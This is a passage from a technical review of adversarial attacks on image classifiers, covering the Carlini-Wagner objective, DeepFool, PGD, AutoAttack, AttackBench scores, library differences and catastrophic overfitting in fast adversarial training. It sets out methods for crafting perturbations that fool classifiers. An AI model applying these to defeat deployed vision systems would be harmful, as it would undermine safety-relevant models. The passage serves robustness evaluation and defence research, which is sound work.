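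FGSM averaged 12% on the same network, but the comparison puts it at a disadvantage. FGSM used one limit for the whole test set, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images, so it changed the easy images far more than necessary. The changes were also measured in L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured both attacks in L-infinity, FGSM's changes were three times as large as DeepFool's, rather than five times.

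### What the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises

Carlini and Wagner start from the same problem, which is to find the shortest change that causes an error and leaves a valid image. "The model is wrong" is a yes-or-no condition with no useful gradient. They replace it with a function $f$ that is zero or less exactly when the attack has succeeded, and add that function to the distance:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

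The constant $c$ sets how much a wrong answer is worth relative to a short change. Their $f$ is the margin $m$, the true class's lead in logits, with a floor at $-\kappa$:

$$f(x') = \max\big(m(x'),\, -\kappa\big)$$

This is the untargeted form, from the documentation of the *Torchattacks* library (2020). Carlini and Wagner ran the attack towards chosen target classes. Their "best case" results, which keep the easiest target for each image, are the closest to an untargeted attack.

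With the confidence parameter $\kappa$ set to 0, $f$ is positive while the model is right and zero once it is wrong. The optimiser then only has to reduce the distance, so it pulls the image back towards the original until $f$ starts to rise again. With $\kappa = 5$, $f$ keeps falling until the wrong class leads by five logits, which requires a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner used high values of $\kappa$ to make adversarial examples that also fool other models. Between two MNIST models, each trained on half the data, nearly all examples transferred at a $\kappa$ of about 20. A tester who wants the smallest distance should set $\kappa$ to zero.

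The margin uses logits because they worked better than probabilities when Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of $f$ on MNIST. In the best case, the logit margin succeeded on every image, with an average distance of 1.94. The same margin computed from probabilities succeeded on only 80% of images, with an average distance of 4.55 where it worked. Cross-entropy always succeeded but needed an average distance of 2.46.

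Carlini and Wagner explain that no single $c$ suits a loss based on probabilities. For cross-entropy, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the clean image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A $c$ large enough to start changing the image is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary, where the optimiser almost ignores the distance. Logits change almost linearly between the two points, so a single $c$ can work throughout if the loss is based on them.

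**Change of variables.** Pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1. PGD clips them after each step, but Carlini and Wagner write the image as a function of a new variable $u$ that may take any value:

$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u) + 1\big)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so $x'$ is always valid. A $u$ of 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, and a $u$ of 2 gives about 0.98. The complete attack is

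$$\min_u\; \left\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u)+1) - x\right\|_2^2 + c\,\max\Big(m\big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh(u)+1)\big),\, -\kappa\Big)$$

Clipping the image after each step gave almost the same average distance in Carlini and Wagner's tests, 1.95 compared with 1.94 for the substitution. But the substitution works with any standard optimiser, including those that use momentum, which work poorly when clipping changes the image between steps.

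Saving an image rounds its pixel values to whole steps, which can undo changes as small as Carlini-Wagner's. The attack's average distance on Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 model was 0.17. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that is about 0.8 of one step on the 0–255 scale. Carlini and Wagner counted an attack as successful only if the example still fooled the model after rounding. When rounding spoiled an example, they repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

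### The search for the constant

The linear example shows what $c$ does. A change of length $s$ straight towards the boundary lowers the score to $1-5s$, so with $\kappa = 0$ the attack minimises

$$s^2 + c\,\max(1-5s,\ 0)$$

Before the boundary, the slope of this expression is $2s - 5c$, so the optimiser stops at $s = 2.5c$ if that is less than 0.20. With $c = 0.04$ it stops at 0.10, halfway to the boundary, and the attack fails. When $c$ is 0.08 or more, the minimum is on the boundary at $s = 0.20$, the same distance DeepFool found.

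On a linear model, any larger $c$ gives the same answer. On a network, a large $c$ makes the optimiser rush towards whichever error is easiest to reach at first, and it may settle at a distant one. In Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the distances grew. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works:

1. Pick a value of $c$ and start from the image, or from a random point near it.
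2. Minimise the formula with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts its step sizes, for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the model is wrong on the result, record the distance and try a smaller $c$. If the model is still right, try a larger one.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and keep the shortest successful change.

Choosing the smallest $c$ that works is a rule of thumb. In 70% of cases, it gave a distance within 5% of the distance from the best $c$, and in 98% of cases the distance was within 30%.

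### Why Carlini-Wagner costs so much more

PGD can stop as soon as the model makes an error, but Carlini-Wagner continues, shrinking the perturbation while keeping the model wrong. It runs a full round of optimisation for each value of $c$. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps, or 200,000 gradients per image. A public copy of the attack's code (*l2_attack.py*; Carlini, 2016) defaults to nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, those defaults allow up to 900 million gradients, 4,500 times as many as one run of 20-step PGD. Random restarts multiply the number of gradients again, though Carlini and colleagues report that they can shorten the distances by about 10%.

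Many of these steps improve the result only slightly. In 92% of cases, Adam came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attack software, limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, including Carlini-Wagner's entire search for $c$. The computation behind a Carlini-Wagner result can therefore differ almost a hundredfold between papers.

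Measured running times differ less than the gradient counts. Carlini and Wagner report that their attack is 10 to 100 times slower than most earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, and 10 times slower than repeated FGSM. These ratios are rough because their L2 code attacked hundreds of images at once on a graphics processor, and they had the FGSM attacks search for the smallest limit that worked. The method is easily fast enough for an attacker with a few images to alter. Its running time matters more in training. Dang and colleagues trained on PGD examples alone because adding Carlini-Wagner examples would have slowed training significantly.

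### How close the distances come to the minimum

The extra computation found much shorter changes than DeepFool did. Carlini and Wagner report these average L2 distances on undefended models:

| Dataset | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.11 | 1.36 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.91 | 0.32 | 2.8 |

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's average perturbation is above 0.5, the usual L2 limit for that dataset, and Carlini-Wagner's is below it. A tester with only DeepFool's figure might think this undefended model had some resistance. The model misclassified a fifth of the images from the start, and Carlini and Wagner's best case counts those as zero, which may explain part of the gap. But that would lower the average by only about a fifth, and Carlini-Wagner's average is about four-fifths lower than DeepFool's.

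Carlini-Wagner can also return perturbations far larger than the minimum. On the adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports a median L2 distance of 3.24 under Carlini-Wagner and 1.15 under a newer minimum-norm attack. At an L2 limit of 2, the model's robust accuracy would appear to be above 50% under Carlini-Wagner, but the newer attack's results prove that it is below 50%.

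Carlini and colleagues recommend starting L2 tests with Carlini-Wagner and tuning its settings to the defence. They consider DeepFool still useful but easier to get wrong, and often find it simpler to run a slower gradient-based attack for many steps.

### From distances to a robustness curve

A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole robustness curve, because the tester can count how many distances exceed each limit. Suppose ten images have L2 distances of

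0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0.

The model already misclassifies the first image, so clean accuracy is 90%. Seven of the ten distances exceed 0.25, five exceed 0.5 and two exceed 1, so robust accuracy is 70%, 50% and 20% at those limits. It is zero from 2.0 onwards. The area under the robust accuracy curve equals the average distance, which is 0.64 here.

An attack with a fixed perturbation limit gives only one point of the curve per run. To draw the rest, the tester can repeat FGSM or PGD at many limits, or search for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds on each image.

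*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the distances are upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, so the measured curve lies on or above the true one. A tester who runs both DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in L2 can keep the shorter distance for each image. The resulting curve is lower than the curve from either attack alone wherever each attack finds the shorter distance for some of the images.

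Curves for two models can also cross, and then the choice of perturbation limit decides which one looks more robust. When Scionis and colleagues moved the L2 limit away from the one used by the RobustBench leaderboard, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ranking. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the number of attack steps as well. This plot distinguishes a defence that fails only after 100 steps from one that fails after ten, even if the attack eventually breaks both completely.

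### Accuracy under an attack with no limit

Papers sometimes report "accuracy under DeepFool" or "accuracy under Carlini-Wagner" without a distance limit. If the attack works, that accuracy should be close to zero for every model, robust or not, because an attacker with no limit could replace a cat with a photograph of a dog. Even an L-infinity limit of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same plain grey square, on which no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate below 100% for an unlimited attack as a sign of incorrect use, and ask testers to report distances instead. A tester who prefers to report accuracy can set a distance threshold and count larger changes as failed attacks, as long as the paper states the threshold.

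Measured robust accuracy may depend on which implementation of an attack the tester uses. Cinà and colleagues ran two libraries' versions of L2 DeepFool on CIFAR-10 models with no limit on distance. Foolbox's version succeeded on 98.6% of images and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's on 84.9%. A tester using the Toolbox version would have measured about 15% robust accuracy under an attack that should leave almost none.

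A badly chosen constant has the same effect in Carlini-Wagner. *Torchattacks* describes $c$ as a setting, and a tester who fixes it too low gets the same result as in the linear example at $c = 0.04$. The attack stops halfway and reports failure, although a perturbation of 0.20 would cause an error and no constraint rules out one of that size.

Dang and colleagues describe DeepFool as a search for the shortest distance across the decision boundary, but they report its result as 83.0% accuracy for a centrally trained model. Comparing that figure with accuracy under PGD requires knowing the attack's distance limit or stopping rule.

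### Converting between L2 and L-infinity

For an image with $n$ values, the two norms of any change satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality becomes an equality when the perturbation changes a single value, and the right one does when it changes every value by the same amount. On CIFAR-10, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 55.4, which gives the L2 length of 1.74 mentioned earlier for an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

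Because of this factor of 55, a guarantee in one norm gives only a weak guarantee in the other. A model with no errors within an L2 distance of 0.5 is certain to withstand L-infinity changes only up to $0.5/55.4$, or about 2.3/255. Perfect resistance at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 guarantees resistance only up to an L2 distance of 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 limit. An average L2 distance is no easier to convert, because a change of length 0.17 could move every value by less than 1/255 or move one value by 43/255.

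At fixed limits, a defence that stops Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack may not stop their other attacks. The linear model, for example, resists every L2 change shorter than 0.20 but fails at an L-infinity limit of 0.15. Carlini and Wagner advise defenders to establish robustness in L2 first because, they argue, a defence that stops their L2 attack will stop the others.

A tester who has the altered images can measure each one in both norms. In the linear case, DeepFool's example shows that an error exists within an L-infinity distance of 0.16, slightly above the actual minimum of 0.143. An attack designed for the norm of interest will usually give a tighter bound.

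### Two different tests called "CW"

The margin works as a loss in other attacks too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, list it among the popular losses for attacks in general, under the name "difference of logits". PGD with this loss, which Mądry and colleagues also labelled "CW", borrows one part of the Carlini-Wagner attack and drops the search for a short change:

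| | Original Carlini-Wagner L2 | PGD with the margin loss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How short a change causes an error? | Is there an error within the limit? |
| Control of size | Penalty weighted by $c$ | Projection after each step |
| Usual norm | L2 | L-infinity |
| Typical settings | $c$ or search rounds, $\kappa$, learning rate, thousands of steps | $\epsilon$, step size, 20 to 100 steps |
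| Natural result | Distance per image | Robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ |

The settings usually show which test a paper ran. A limit of 8/255 with a step size points to PGD, and a learning rate with a number of binary-search rounds points to the original Carlini-Wagner attack. The norm alone is not enough to identify the test, because Carlini and Wagner also published an L-infinity attack that looks for the smallest change. It penalises every pixel change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

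If a paper omits the settings of its "CW" attack, the reported accuracy can help readers identify which version was used. PGD with the margin loss usually gives an accuracy within a few points of ordinary PGD at the same limit, as it did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model. The original Carlini-Wagner attack with no distance threshold should leave accuracy near zero. A "CW" accuracy far above the PGD accuracy fits neither pattern. It may result from an unstated L2 threshold or a search that stopped too early, and readers can only determine which from the code.

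## Benchmarks that compare the attacks with one another

The paper that introduced DeepFool reported that the attack made smaller changes to inputs than FGSM, and the Carlini-Wagner paper reported smaller changes than DeepFool's. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Carlini and Wagner's L-infinity attack also made smaller changes than FGSM and BIM and succeeded more often.

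Mądry and colleagues instead compared attacks on adversarially trained networks. The smaller of their two CIFAR-10 networks kept 51.7% accuracy under FGSM, 47.1% under seven steps of PGD and 43.7% under 20 steps. The attacks ranked in the same order on the larger network, where switching to the margin loss made little difference to PGD.

Each of these papers chose its own models, settings and measure of success, and the inventors of an attack usually ran the competing attacks themselves. Carlini and Wagner, for example, wrote their own versions of DeepFool, FGSM and BIM. Settings alone can determine which attack appears stronger. In *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018), one CIFAR-10 network kept 77.8% accuracy under L2 DeepFool. The same network was tested against the original Carlini-Wagner attack with two settings that were common at the time. With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1,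 the attack was stronger than DeepFool and left 65.4% accuracy, but with 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.01, it was weaker and left 88.2%.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would not have to choose any settings. They blamed many inflated robustness figures on PGD's fixed step size, its cross-entropy loss, and the habit of testing with PGD alone.

A fixed step size forces a compromise between exploring the allowed region and climbing one peak of the loss accurately. APGD, their version of PGD, starts with long steps and shortens them when progress stalls. The first step size is $2\epsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

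- Fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and APGD did not shorten the step there.

After halving the step size, APGD resumes from the best image found so far. In the earlier curved example, PGD with a full-limit step never found the error. APGD would halve the step at the first checkpoint, and its next step would land on the error at $t=0.5$.

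Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. APGD reduced accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. On average, though, it reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point more than the most successful single version of PGD. The choice of loss mattered more. The models' average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy and 49.46% with the margin loss.

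AutoAttack uses a third loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Write $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits:

$$L_{\text{DLR}} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\ne y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If the true class has a logit of 5 and the others have 3 and 1, the DLR loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes neither this loss nor the model's predictions, but it makes the model so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero. The DLR loss brought APGD's average down to 48.53%. It was also more reliable than the margin loss, which was up to 21 points worse on a single model and never more than five points better.

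The complete AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, and each one receives only the images that survived the attacks before it:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a minimum-norm attack that, like DeepFool, treats the boundary between classes as flat near the image. It also aims at nine classes in turn.
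4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's output scores but no gradients, for up to 5,000 queries.

FGSM, DeepFool and the original Carlini-Wagner attack are not among the four.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from published defences. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of a figure that the defence's developers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

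The four attacks in AutoAttack give similar results on some models and very different results on others. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the three gradient-based attacks left accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%, Square Attack left 53.10%, and all four together left 44.04%. In their worst cases on other models, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four did, Square Attack 70 points higher and FAB 59 points higher. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss always came within 12 points of the best, though Square Attack was the strongest of the four on the MNIST models.

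RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardized benchmark of adversarial robustness. Croce and colleagues run the attacks themselves instead of relying on submitted figures. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further, they list that figure too. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.56% under another attack. The leaderboard excludes models that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation for each prediction, because no standard attack tests them reliably.

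Croce and colleagues also warned that researchers had commonly tested new L-infinity attacks on the same two defences, so some attacks may work especially well against those two.

### AttackBench and its optimality score

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to rank attacks instead of models. They took 102 implementations of about 20 attacks from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, and ran them on nine networks. Five of the networks classify CIFAR-10 images: one is undefended, two are adversarially trained, one has a certified defence, and one has a defence that obscures its gradients. The other four classify ImageNet photographs, and three of those are adversarially trained.

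AttackBench allows every attack up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 gradient steps. Not every attack uses the full budget, and FGSM used only about 60 passes. AttackBench also keeps the best adversarial example an attack finds, even if the attack's own code would return a later, worse one.

To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm ones, AttackBench searches for the smallest limit at which FGSM, BIM or PGD succeeds on each image. It doubles or halves the limit until one attempt fails and another succeeds, then narrows the gap between those two limits. The attempts share the 2,000 passes, as do the rounds of Carlini-Wagner's search for $c$.

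The score compares robustness curves. AttackBench first takes the shortest distance that any of the attacks found for each image, which gives the lowest known curve for the network. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the limit at which that curve reaches zero, and $A^*$ the area under it. Let $A$ be the area under the curve of the attack being scored, up to the same limit, and $\rho(0)$ the network's clean accuracy. Then

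$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}$$

The product $\rho(0)\,\epsilon_0$ is the area for an attack that never succeeds, so such an attack scores 0. An attack that matches the shortest known distance on every image scores 1, or 100%. The global score is the average over the networks.

In the earlier example of ten images, the distances range from 0 to 2.0 and average 0.64. If no attack found shorter distances, an attack whose distances are all twice as long would still score about 66%. Clean accuracy is 0.9 and $\epsilon_0$ is 2.0, so the largest possible area is 1.8. The weaker attack has an area of only 1.04, because distances beyond 2.0 count as 2.0, and its score is $(1.8-1.04)/(1.8-0.64)$.

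The most resistant image in the test set determines $\epsilon_0$, so one extreme image can widen the range and push scores towards 100%. The score also measures closeness to the best of the tested attacks, which may not find the true minimum.

### Scores for each attack

These are average scores, in percent, over the five CIFAR-10 networks. A range covers the versions in different libraries.

| Attack | L-infinity | L2 |
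|---|---|---|
| APGD (original code) | 97.5 | 92.9 |
| BIM | 94.6 | 23–88 |
| PGD | 88–93 | 55–83 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62–63 | 65–82 |
| FGSM | 62.9 | 38 |
| DeepFool | 46.8 | 32–41 |

The L2 row for FGSM refers to a version that steps along the gradient instead of its sign. BIM's L-infinity score is surprisingly high for an attack from 2016, only three points below APGD's. BIM's score reached 98 on ImageNet.

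Foolbox's L2 version of DeepFool nearly always caused an error eventually, but it scored low because its changes were often much larger than necessary. In the extreme case, on the network with obscured gradients, it succeeded on every image but scored 0.9%.

Some published scores look too high for versions that often fail. On the undefended network, Torchattacks' version of APGD made one forward pass per image and calculated no gradients. Its 5.2% success rate presumably comes from images that the network already got wrong. The formula should give it an L-infinity score of about zero, but the published score is 66. The same problem may make the lowest Carlini-Wagner figure in L2 look better than it should, because that figure comes from a version that failed on about a fifth of the images.

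Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the strongest attacks normalise or project the gradient, so its size does not determine the step length, and that none of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. This supports Croce and Hein's case for adaptive steps, although BIM's result suggests that many small fixed steps combined with a search over perturbation limits are nearly as effective in L-infinity.

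### The same attack in different libraries

The largest gap between two versions of one attack was for APGD in the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. The original code scored 90.9% on the CIFAR-10 networks, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored 26%. In a later summary, Cinà and colleagues attribute the higher score to another library, AdvLib, instead of the original code.

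Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which was five in the Toolbox and one in the original. Restarts normally strengthen an attack, but here they used up the passes at each limit, and the search ended before it had tried smaller limits. This may not be the whole explanation, because the higher-scoring code is a variant of APGD designed for the L1 norm. The Toolbox's version did much better in L-infinity than in L1, scoring 77.5% compared with the original's 97.5%.

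On ImageNet, the original APGD did much worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 39.1% against 97% in L-infinity and 36.2% against 95.9% in L2. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the DLR loss. The loss alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 60 points, because on the ImageNet model that Croce and Hein tested at a limit of 4/255, APGD left 31.0% accuracy with cross-entropy and 27.7% with the targeted DLR loss.

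No library was best in every case. AdvLib had the strongest PGD in L-infinity and the weakest in L2. For BIM in L2, Foolbox's version scored 88% and the Toolbox's 23%, a wider gap than the one between PGD and FGSM in either norm. Inefficient code is also at a disadvantage under an equal budget. On three of the five networks, the Toolbox's DeepFool used all 2,000 passes and still failed on about a fifth of the images. On two of those three, Foolbox's version succeeded on every image with fewer than 200 passes. Some of the Toolbox version's failures may therefore come from running out of passes.

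Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors. For example, the Torchattacks version of DeepFool could crash while processing a batch of images. A paper that names only the attack omits the library, which can matter more than the choice of attack.

### Minimum-norm ensembles compared with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues used AttackBench's score to choose combinations of attacks that together come close to the lowest known curve. The pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts its limit as it runs. It did not include DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

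Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds passes to whichever attack improves the average score most per extra pass. It stops at a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensembles on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images for each model. At 12,000 passes, the number of the 13 models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack was:

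| Norm | Whole robustness curve | Standard limit only | Average difference in robust accuracy at the standard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower with the ensemble |
| L2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower with the ensemble |
| L-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack |

The comparison over whole curves favours the ensembles, because the algorithm chose them to do well on that measure. AutoAttack works at one limit at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to build its curve by running it at ten limits and drawing straight lines between the results. The comparison at the standard limit favours AutoAttack, because it targets a single limit and the ensembles were chosen for the whole curve. The attacks also used different amounts of computation. AutoAttack used 192 passes per image on a model it broke completely and about 7,000 on the most robust ones. The ensembles'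 advantage in L2 does not depend on a larger budget, since the ensemble with the smallest budget already matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard limit on all 13 models.

The comparison is reassuring for published L-infinity results, because AutoAttack and the ensemble never differed by more than 0.9 points at the standard limit on any of the 13 models. In L2 the gap reached 4.8 points on one ImageNet model, which kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble. All the attacks in the ensembles rely on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that the ensembles do not give a faithful result for defences that obscure gradients. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, for such cases.

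The L2 curves of two CIFAR-10 models cross. At the standard limit, AutoAttack left 71.1% accuracy on a model trained against L-infinity attacks and 58.9% on a model trained against three norms at once. At larger limits, the second model is more accurate. Scionis and colleagues also ranked the models by the area under the whole curve, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model that matches the most robust model in the pool on each image. The two models scored almost the same, at 59.5% and 60.4%. On ImageNet, all ten models moved at least two places in the L-infinity ranking as the limit changed.

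Changing the norm changes the models' ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first of 20 under L-infinity attacks ranks 16th under L2 attacks, and a model trained against L1 attacks ranks third under L2 and 16th under L-infinity.

### Which orderings hold across networks

AttackBench's separate scores for each network show how often one attack beats another. This table takes the highest-scoring version of each attack and counts the CIFAR-10 networks, out of five, on which the first attack scored higher than the second:

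| Comparison | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD over FGSM | 5 | 5 |
| PGD over DeepFool | 5 | 5 |
| PGD over Carlini-Wagner | 5 | 3 |
| Carlini-Wagner over DeepFool | 3 | 5 |
| Carlini-Wagner over FGSM | 3 | 5 |
| DeepFool over FGSM | 1 | 4 |

PGD's lead over FGSM is the most dependable result. In L-infinity, every library's version of PGD beat FGSM on all five networks. In L2, the result depends on the library, and AdvLib's PGD lost to FGSM on two of the networks.

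Carlini-Wagner's lead over DeepFool in L2 also holds up, though it was tiny on the network with the certified defence. Carlini-Wagner and PGD performed similarly in L2 at this budget, with scores within 1.5 points of each other on three of the networks.

In L-infinity, Carlini-Wagner does far worse on AttackBench than its inventors' comparison would suggest. Carlini and Wagner found that it beat repeated FGSM steps (BIM), but on AttackBench's undefended network BIM scored 98.4% and the better version of Carlini-Wagner scored 61%. The budget is a likely reason, because the L-infinity attack lowers its threshold a little at a time and has to optimise again each time. Its score also varies widely between models. AdvLib's version scored 94.9% on one adversarially trained network and 0.6% on the other, although it eventually caused an error on every image in both cases.

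Whether DeepFool or FGSM is stronger depends on both the norm and the model. On the undefended network, DeepFool was stronger in both norms, as in the original comparison. In L-infinity it was weaker on all four defended networks, by less than one point on one and by 35 points on another. Most evaluations of federated defences report FGSM in L-infinity on defended models, and AttackBench gives no general reason to expect DeepFool to be the harder test there.

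## Experiments in which a model resists one attack and fails another

A white-box attack can fail because the model makes no errors within the perturbation limit, or because the gradient does not lead to the errors that exist. Researchers call the second case gradient masking, and it can arise by accident during training or by a defence's design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the perturbation limits that the defences' inventors had set.

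### Training on FGSM examples can protect against FGSM alone

Adversarial training with FGSM is attractive because it takes far less computation than training with PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network in several ways at a limit of 8/255. They then attacked each version with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
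|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues named the failure catastrophic overfitting. The network gains some real robustness early in training, then suddenly loses all of it, even on the training images. Stopping training early preserves some of that robustness, if the trainer keeps checking PGD accuracy on a small batch.

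Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) report in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that a model's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around the 23rd pass through the training data. Its accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a tester who ran only FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled.

To find out what had changed, they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point within the limit:

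$$\text{gradient alignment} = \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big), \qquad \eta_i \text{ random between } -\epsilon \text{ and } +\epsilon$$

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at the clean image and the gradient at another point in the allowed region. It is 1 if the loss is linear throughout the region, in which case FGSM finds the worst possible change. During the collapse, average alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, equivalent to the angle growing from about 18 degrees to about 87, so the gradient at the clean image had become almost useless as a guide to the rest of the region.

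In the earlier curved example, the network's margin is positive at the clean image and at the point FGSM reaches, but negative in between. FGSM training lowers the loss only at the point FGSM reaches, so a network with this shape can have a low training loss and still misclassify the image at half the perturbation limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a network with a single layer of four filters can also collapse. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which strongly amplifies noise, and setting that filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

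Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps FGSM training because training examples need to cover the whole allowed region. Without one, FGSM changes each pixel value by the full limit, or by nothing where the gradient is zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training on PGD examples after pushing every pixel change to the full limit, up or down. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so covering the whole region does not seem to matter much.

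They argue instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, and that a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. For an image with $n$ values and a step size of $\alpha$, the typical (root-mean-square) L2 length is

$$\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

With a limit of 8/255 and a step of 10/255, the perturbation's length is about $7.1/255$ times $\sqrt{n}$, compared with $8/255$ times $\sqrt{n}$ for plain FGSM. As the formula predicts, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 worked about as well as the random start. It gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping. The formula also fits the zero accuracy that Wong and colleagues measured with a step of 16/255. A step of twice the limit moves every pixel value to the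 edge of its allowed range wherever it starts, so the perturbation is as long as plain FGSM's.

A random start delays the collapse of FGSM training but does not prevent it. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, it raised the largest perturbation limit at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy under PGD still fell to zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) left out the random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time, which suggests that successful FGSM training depends more on recovering from collapses than on the random start.

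Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at a limit of 32/255 but made training about three times slower than with FGSM alone. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) prevents the collapse with less computation by adding noise to the training images, and also attributes the benefit to a more linear loss near each image. The loss of linearity is well documented, but why it happens so abruptly during training is less clear. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) still considers the mechanism inadequately explained.

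Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no such collapse with plain FGSM training on ImageNet at limits of 2/255 and 4/255, but two-step PGD training did collapse on CIFAR-10 at larger limits.

### Very large logits can stop FGSM and PGD

Take a model with two classes, and let $g$ be the true class's logit minus the other's. The model gives the other class a probability of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}$$

and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

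$$\nabla_x L = -p\,\nabla_x g$$

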